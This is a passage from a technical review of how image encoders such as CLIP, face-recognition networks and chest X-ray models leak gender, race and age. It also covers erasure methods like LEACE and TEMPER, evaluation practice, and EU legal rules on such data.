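FairFace and MIAP consist mostly of public Flickr photographs, so an encoder trained on web data may have seen some of them, perhaps with a caption that mentions a woman or a grandfather. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that similar exposure may explain why two large models were so accurate on Hollywood celebrities, but they did not test this. The overlap checks on CLIP found only small effects on accuracy, but they don't cover encoders trained on other data.

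If the pretraining data are public, an auditor can search them for near-copies of the test photographs and compare the log-loss with and without the matches. Otherwise, the best test uses photographs taken after the encoder's training data were collected. New photographs of celebrities are less suitable, because the encoder may have been trained on older photographs of the same people.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

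A probe may learn habits of one dataset that are useless elsewhere. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained full networks on FairFace and UTKFace and tested each on both. For non-White faces, the results were:

| Trained on | Gender, FairFace | Gender, UTKFace | Age, FairFace | Age, UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 94.4% | 93.9% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| UTKFace | 82.3% | 92.5% | 41.8% | 61.7% |

The first row shows that gender is not hard to read from FairFace's pictures, but UTKFace was a poor dataset for learning how to read it. Someone who trained only on UTKFace and tested on FairFace might therefore blame FairFace's pictures for the low score. Meister and colleagues saw a similar effect with whole scenes, where a network trained on COCO had an AUC of 91.2% on Open Images, ten points higher than one trained on Open Images itself.

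A leakage audit should therefore run all four combinations of training and test data, after merging race categories and age groups so that the labels match. If a probe trained on the other dataset does badly but one trained on the same dataset does well, the embeddings contain the information and the first probe failed to transfer. If both do badly, the test pictures or labels may be difficult. The transferred probe's log-loss also includes any miscalibration from the change of dataset, so it helps to refit the temperature and class constants on a few hundred labelled pictures from the new source. Evidence that one encoder leaks more than another is much stronger if it holds in all four combinations than if it holds in a single dataset.

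### Alternative datasets

Meta's Casual Conversations v2 contains videos of people who agreed to take part and reported their own age and gender. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) lists it as having 5,600 people and 26,000 videos, with labels for skin tone and lighting but not race. Sony AI's 2025 Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains photographs of people who consented to the use of their images and reported details such as their age, pronouns and ancestry.

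FACET collects more detailed impressions. Trained annotators from six countries labelled 50,000 people in 32,000 images. They could record a gender presentation outside the binary, and three annotators judged each person's skin tone on a ten-step scale. FACET also has labels for lighting and for how much of the person is visible, so it can be used to test the effect of picture quality. Gustafson and colleagues left out race because they do not consider it visually salient and because misclassification can cause distress.

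| Dataset | Helps with | Leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | Consent; guessed ages; whether embeddings predict self-reported gender | No race labels; volunteers may differ from the people in a product's pictures |
| FHIBE | Consent; guessed ages; whether embeddings predict self-reported ancestry | Ancestry is not the race a stranger would perceive; volunteers may be unrepresentative |
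| FACET | Presentation outside the binary; skin tone; lighting and visibility | No self-reported identity or race; labelling errors; cues in the scene |

Adding label options does not guarantee enough people in each group to measure. FACET's annotators placed only 95 people outside the gender binary. If per-image losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the 95% interval for that group's mean loss would be about ±0.20 nats. FACET's terms also prohibit training on its annotations, so an auditor would have to train the probe on another dataset, which again raises the problem of whether it transfers.

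Self-reported labels are not automatically better than perceived ones for a leakage score. A probe may predict self-reported gender less well than perceived gender only because identity is less visible than presentation. The most informative design has both labels for the same photographs. Where a dataset's terms allow it, an auditor could ask a panel to add perceived labels to photographs of people who have described themselves, then train one probe on each set of labels. The most interesting cases are people whose two labels differ, because they show whether the embedding contains information only about how a person looks to others or also about how they describe themselves.

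## What a leakage score says about harm, and whether removal works

Suppose a company stores CLIP embeddings of job applicants' photographs, and a probe predicts perceived gender from them with a log-loss of 0.12. This means a classifier can decode perceived gender from the embeddings. The company's hiring software may also use gender, it may treat women worse, and anyone who obtained the embeddings may be able to profile the applicants, but each of these claims needs evidence that a probe can't supply.

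### Decoding, use, harm and profiling

A probe is trained to use whatever in the embedding predicts gender, but a classifier trained for another task may give that part of the embedding almost no weight. To show that hiring software uses gender, an auditor therefore has to change the gender information it receives and see whether its output changes. Comparing its average scores for women and men is weaker evidence, because the two groups of applicants may differ in other ways that matter for the job.

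Whether software treats one group worse depends on outcomes, so an auditor needs the software's decisions for each group, the correct answers where they exist, and a stated standard of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires the software to select the same share of each group, while other standards compare error rates. Software can also fail one group without using gender, for instance if that group's photographs are darker and the software makes more mistakes on dark photographs.

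Profiling requires someone who can obtain the embeddings, has labelled examples from the same encoder, and can connect the embeddings to real people. Embeddings stolen together with names and photographs add little to what the thief can learn from the names and photographs themselves. Log-loss measures only how well the attribute can be predicted from the embeddings. *TEMPER* considers the theft or sharing of face-recognition templates, the embeddings that a recognition system stores for its enrolled users. An attacker who already has a labelled template of the same person can match it to the stolen or shared one and read the gender from the label, so the study counts only predictions about people for whom the attacker has no labels.

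### Leakage and association bias

A CLIP-style model links a picture to an occupation through the score *z·t*, where *z* is the image embedding and *t* is the text embedding of the occupation. The average difference in this score between pictures of men and women is

$$\mathbb{E}[z\cdot t\mid \text{man}] - \mathbb{E}[z\cdot t\mid \text{woman}] = t\cdot(\mu_{\text{man}}-\mu_{\text{woman}})$$

where the two μ vectors are the average embeddings of each group. The difference is zero whenever *t* is at right angles to the line between the averages, however far apart they are. A model can therefore have no association between gender and "nurse" even if a probe reads gender perfectly. A nonzero difference does imply some leakage, because the score itself then carries information about gender.

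Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured how much balanced training data weakens such associations. They trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with the data balanced to remove the correlations of gender with occupation and with related objects, and one without this balancing. They then randomly selected a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and used the model to choose which one showed, say, a nurse. The parity gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. Balancing cut the largest gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP.

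Much of the association remained after balancing. On FairFace, the share of pairs in which the model chose the favoured gender fell from about 69% to about 65%. These figures are for the occupation with the largest gap, which may not be the same occupation before and after balancing. The balanced model was slightly better at ordinary tasks, with zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rising from 77.0% to 77.5%. Leakage may not have fallen at all, since balancing did not significantly change how well the team's CLIP models recognised gender.

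Representation bias, a model's tendency to favour one gender in pictures that give no evidence of it, is different again. Its exact definition is the largest distance between a group's target share, usually 50% for each gender, and the average probability the model gives that group:

$$\text{representation bias} = \max_k\left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\right|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the target and $f_k(x)$ is the probability of group *k* for picture *x*. This score fell sharply in *SigLIP 2* after training on de-biased data.

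The two kinds of bias also respond differently to training. In the experiments on CLIP, representation bias followed the most recent training data, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. Balancing gender against related objects as well as occupations reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse. A developer could therefore report a large improvement in one of these scores while the other, or leakage, barely changed.

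### How linear erasure works

Erasure changes the embeddings so that a probe can no longer predict the attribute. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a widely used method that targets linear probes. For an attribute with two groups, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together.
2. Subtract one group's average embedding from the other's to get the difference δ.
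3. Rescale the embeddings so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
4. Remove the part of each whitened embedding that lies along the whitened δ.
5. Undo the whitening.

The steps combine into one formula:

$$r(z) = z - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a single number for each image, so LEACE moves all embeddings along the same line, but by different amounts. The fraction is on average exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, which cancels δ and leaves both groups with the same average embedding. LEACE changes the embeddings less, in average squared distance, than any other linear correction that achieves this. For FairFace's seven race categories, it would remove up to six directions instead of one.

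Equal averages are enough to defeat a linear probe. Log-loss is a convex function of the probe's raw scores, so replacing each embedding with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss. After LEACE that average, written $\bar z$, is the same for everyone, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(z),y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(s(\bar z),y)] \;\ge\; L_{\text{ref}}$$

where *s* gives the probe's raw scores and ℓ is the penalty. The middle term is the loss of a probe that gives every image the same probabilities, and no such probe can beat the class shares. A linear probe's information gain is therefore zero at best.

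Fair PCA meets the same condition while also shortening the embedding. Unlike ordinary PCA, it chooses only among directions at right angles to δ:

$$\max_{U}\ \mathrm{tr}(U^{\top}\Sigma U)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U^{\top}U=I,\ \ U^{\top}\delta=0$$

The columns of *U* are the directions it keeps. Both groups have the same average along each one, so linear probes fail for the same reason as with LEACE.

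A nonlinear probe can still succeed because groups with equal averages may differ in other ways. Suppose one number in the erased embedding is 0 for all men, −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe can't use the number, but a network that squares it identifies everyone's gender.

A neural network can still read gender from embeddings of real faces after linear erasure. *TEMPER* applied LEACE to embeddings from a face-recognition network, then trained new classifiers to predict gender. The balanced accuracy of logistic regression fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, about chance, while a neural network scored 95.8% before erasure and 96.0% after. By the earlier calculation for CLIP, 96% accuracy on balanced classes implies at least 0.53 nats of information about gender, out of a possible 0.69.

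The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On new images the group averages differ slightly, and the error grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting images. He et al. tested LEACE on CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE embeddings of CelebA portraits, using 85 pairs of attributes with one as the task and the other as the secret. On people who were not in the fitting data, linear attackers had average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. These averages cover many harmless attributes, such as high cheekbones, so they aren't estimates for gender.

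### Fairness and privacy in chest X-ray models

Askari and Golnari tested whether the same erasure would improve both fairness and privacy. They trained small classifiers to find diseases from frozen embeddings of chest X-rays, using 15,000 patients from the CheXpert dataset. They then erased sex, race and age together with LEACE and repeated the measurements. New probes had the following AUCs:

| Encoder | Attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | Network, before | Network, after |
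|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

After LEACE was applied, a neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays. Even a linear probe recovered some information about sex, perhaps because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to embeddings of single images but ran the probes on each patient's average embedding.

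The fairness measure was underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls a patient with disease healthy. With BiomedCLIP and a neural-network classifier, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure changed the classifiers' errors, which is good evidence that the classifiers had been using age-related information. AUC fell slightly, by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

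The effect on other groups was less clear. BiomedCLIP's gap for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below the largest group to 3.5 points above it. Its gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no change.

To test privacy, they used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a patient's record was in a classifier's training data. They trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and checked whether a classifier's scores revealed which patients it had seen. For neural networks on RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Patients whose sex, race or age was easiest to read were no easier to identify as members. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation between how easily an attribute could be read and how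 easily the patient could be identified as a member was at most 0.035 in absolute value.

A simpler classifier protected much better than erasure did against membership inference, which reveals whether someone's record was used for training. Replacing the neural network with a linear classifier lowered the attack's AUC from 0.907 to 0.694, and disease detection was just as good. But the study doesn't show that demographic leakage is harmless to privacy. Profiling is a separate risk because it reveals a person's attributes, and an attacker could still read sex from RAD-DINO after erasure.

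The failure against neural networks carries over to photographs of faces, as the CelebA and face-recognition experiments show. The finding about membership may also carry over, because it depends on how the classifiers were trained, but it would need to be tested on face data. The fairness result is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how age relates to disease in one hospital's records, and a second X-ray dataset had a different pattern of gaps. RAD-DINO's pretraining data also included CheXpert.

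### Erasure when the attribute is related to the task

Erasing a sensitive attribute is harder when it is related to the task the embeddings should support. In the medical example from He and colleagues, the task is detecting a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. Among the 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, a difference (β) of 0.77.

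Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore already make a good guess about the tube. Ranking the X-rays by diagnosis alone gives an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{|\beta|}{2} = 0.886$$

He and colleagues call this imputation. Conditional leakage is what the embedding adds. They measure it by how well an attacker can detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

After LEACE, attackers who saw only RAD-DINO embeddings could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Their AUC across all patients was 0.804. Most of this overall score depends on comparisons between patients with different diagnoses, so a hospital that saw only that it was below 0.886 might wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

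LEACE also reduced performance on the permitted task, detecting a collapsed lung. A linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE makes every linear classifier's average score equal for patients with and without a tube, although far more of those with a tube have a collapsed lung. If the average scores of people with and without a collapsed lung differ by *d* in both groups, patients with tubes must score β*d* (77% of that difference) lower on average than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube.

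Erasing gender from image embeddings could cause the same problem for a tool that uses them to detect beards. Men have beards far more often than women, so equal average scores would require lower beard scores for all men.

He and colleagues' alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It restored the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865, with conditional leakage about the same as after LEACE, at 0.767. This is a clear improvement when the task and the attribute are closely related, but over the 85 CelebA pairs, most of which are only weakly related, the benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some erasers can increase leakage, such as one that subtracts the overall difference between groups, which raised a neural network's conditional AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

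### Removing gender from face-recognition embeddings

*TEMPER* also targets nonlinear attackers. It shortens each face-recognition template with a linear transformation that starts from PCA and trains together with an attribute classifier. The transformation learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, while an extra loss term keeps two templates of the same person as similar as before.

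Face recognition can't keep all its accuracy if gender is removed completely, because a template that identifies a person exactly also determines that person's gender label. A practical test of removal therefore measures how much recognition accuracy remains at a given level of leakage.

With the original templates, the strongest attacker predicted gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy. At a threshold that accepted one in a thousand non-matching pairs, the system recognised 97.6% of matching pairs and wrongly rejected the rest. The new method reduced gender accuracy to at most 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the system then recognised only 82.4% of matching pairs. The best earlier method recognised 76.7% at the same level of leakage. Allowing gender accuracy of up to 60% would raise the new method's recognition rate to 94.2%.

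Much of the drop in gender accuracy came from shortening the template. PCA alone, which cut the template from 512 numbers to 22 without using gender labels, reduced gender accuracy to 58.4%. That was more than 80% of the reduction the full method achieved at the same length. Any removal method that also shortens embeddings should therefore be compared with plain PCA.

Removing ethnicity was less successful. The accuracy of attackers trained on the original source of labelled faces fell to 27.5% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four groups, but recognition also fell, to 79.6%. Attackers trained on other people from the test dataset exceeded 27.5% on every version they were tested on. On one version, attacker accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Gender removal held up better, and one version also stayed close to chance against these attackers.

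### Fairer predictions without hiding gender

Shkabrii and colleagues aim for fairer predictions rather than privacy. Their method, FairSplit, trains a small network on top of a frozen encoder and splits its output into two parts. It makes the part that the classifier uses less statistically dependent on gender and moves gender information into the other part.

They first trained the split on CLIP features to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA. They then froze the split and trained a new linear classifier to predict whether a person looked young. The split reduced the gap between the shares of women and men classified as young from 21.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranked young people above the others, fell from 96.5% to 93.1%. On DINOv2 features, the gap fell from 23.5 to 9.1 points and average precision from 95.2% to 90.9%.

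Across four tasks on CLIP features, linear probes predicted gender from the classifier's part with only 50% to 64% balanced accuracy, but neural networks reached 89% to 97%, including 97.2% on the cheekbone split used in the experiment above. The method therefore made a linear classifier's predictions depend much less on gender while leaving gender easy to decode. That could be a worthwhile improvement for an employer worried about its own linear classifier, but it would do little to stop someone who steals the embeddings from predicting gender.

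The loss in accuracy depends on how much the correct answers differ between groups. If women and men differ by Δπ in how often the true label is positive, and by ΔDP in how often the classifier predicts a positive label, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least Δπ − ΔDP. Shkabrii and colleagues varied Δπ in a smile-recognition task. The loss in average precision grew from 0.9 points when Δπ was 5 points to 6.7 points when Δπ was 45 points.

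### How to test whether removal worked

The test should use a new, stronger probe on new data, because a classifier used during removal can understate how much information remains. In one variant of the face-recognition method, the classifier used during training could predict gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a neural network trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. LEACE has a more extreme version of this problem, since a linear probe on the data used to fit it has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction.

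He and colleagues fit the eraser on one group of people, train the attackers on the erased embeddings of a second, and test on a third, with no one in more than one group. The attackers should include nonlinear probes as well as logistic regression. If an attacker might have access to labelled pictures similar to the target's, the test should include attackers trained on such pictures. When the task and the attribute are related, the auditor should also test within each task label.

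An attacker can look harmless only because it was poorly trained. In *TEMPER*, a deep network trained without standardised inputs or class weights assigned every picture to the larger gender class. If the score is log-loss, the attacker's probabilities also need temperature scaling.

The auditor must also check that the embeddings still work. One earlier method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to near chance by making everyone's template almost identical, but the system then recognised fewer than 0.1% of matching pairs.

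Removal protects only the changed embeddings. *FairNVT*, for example, leaves the frozen encoder unchanged. It adds random noise to a branch trained to capture the sensitive attribute, then passes the noisy branch and a separate task branch to the classifier. If a company keeps the original embeddings or the photographs, an attacker who obtains them could still infer the attribute.

### What EU law covers

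Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Exceptions include explicit consent and, under certain conditions, research. Gender and age aren't on the Article 9 list, so they count as ordinary personal data, which still need a legal basis. The list also includes biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. This covers face-recognition templates but may not cover a CLIP embedding that a company uses only for photo search.

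A company that predicts people's race from their embeddings and records the results is very likely processing data protected by Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article can cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. It is less clear whether the article also covers merely storing embeddings that leak race. Under the GDPR's recitals, photographs do not automatically count as sensitive data, and a low log-loss when predicting race from embeddings is not enough to determine whether the embeddings do.

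The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race or certain other traits, such as political opinions and sexual orientation, but gender and age are not on the list. The ban applies to the categorising system, so an encoder isn't illegal just because a probe can read race from it. The article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. An audit on a public dataset seems closer to that exemption than an app that reports each customer's race, but the article does not mention leakage audits.

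Other systems that sort people by "sensitive or protected attributes" are high-risk under Annex III of the Act and must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Gender and age are protected under EU discrimination law, so this wording could cover them. However, the Act's recital 54 refers to the GDPR's list, which includes neither. Article 50 also requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to a biometric categorisation system, with an exception for some criminal investigations.

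| Rule | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9: sensitive personal data | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 5: banned categorisation | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Annex III: high-risk categorisation | Unclear | Yes, where not banned | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 50: duty to inform people | Yes | Yes, where not banned | Yes |

Under the Act as adopted, the duties in the last two rows start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and amending the GDPR, so these rules are best checked against the latest consolidated texts.
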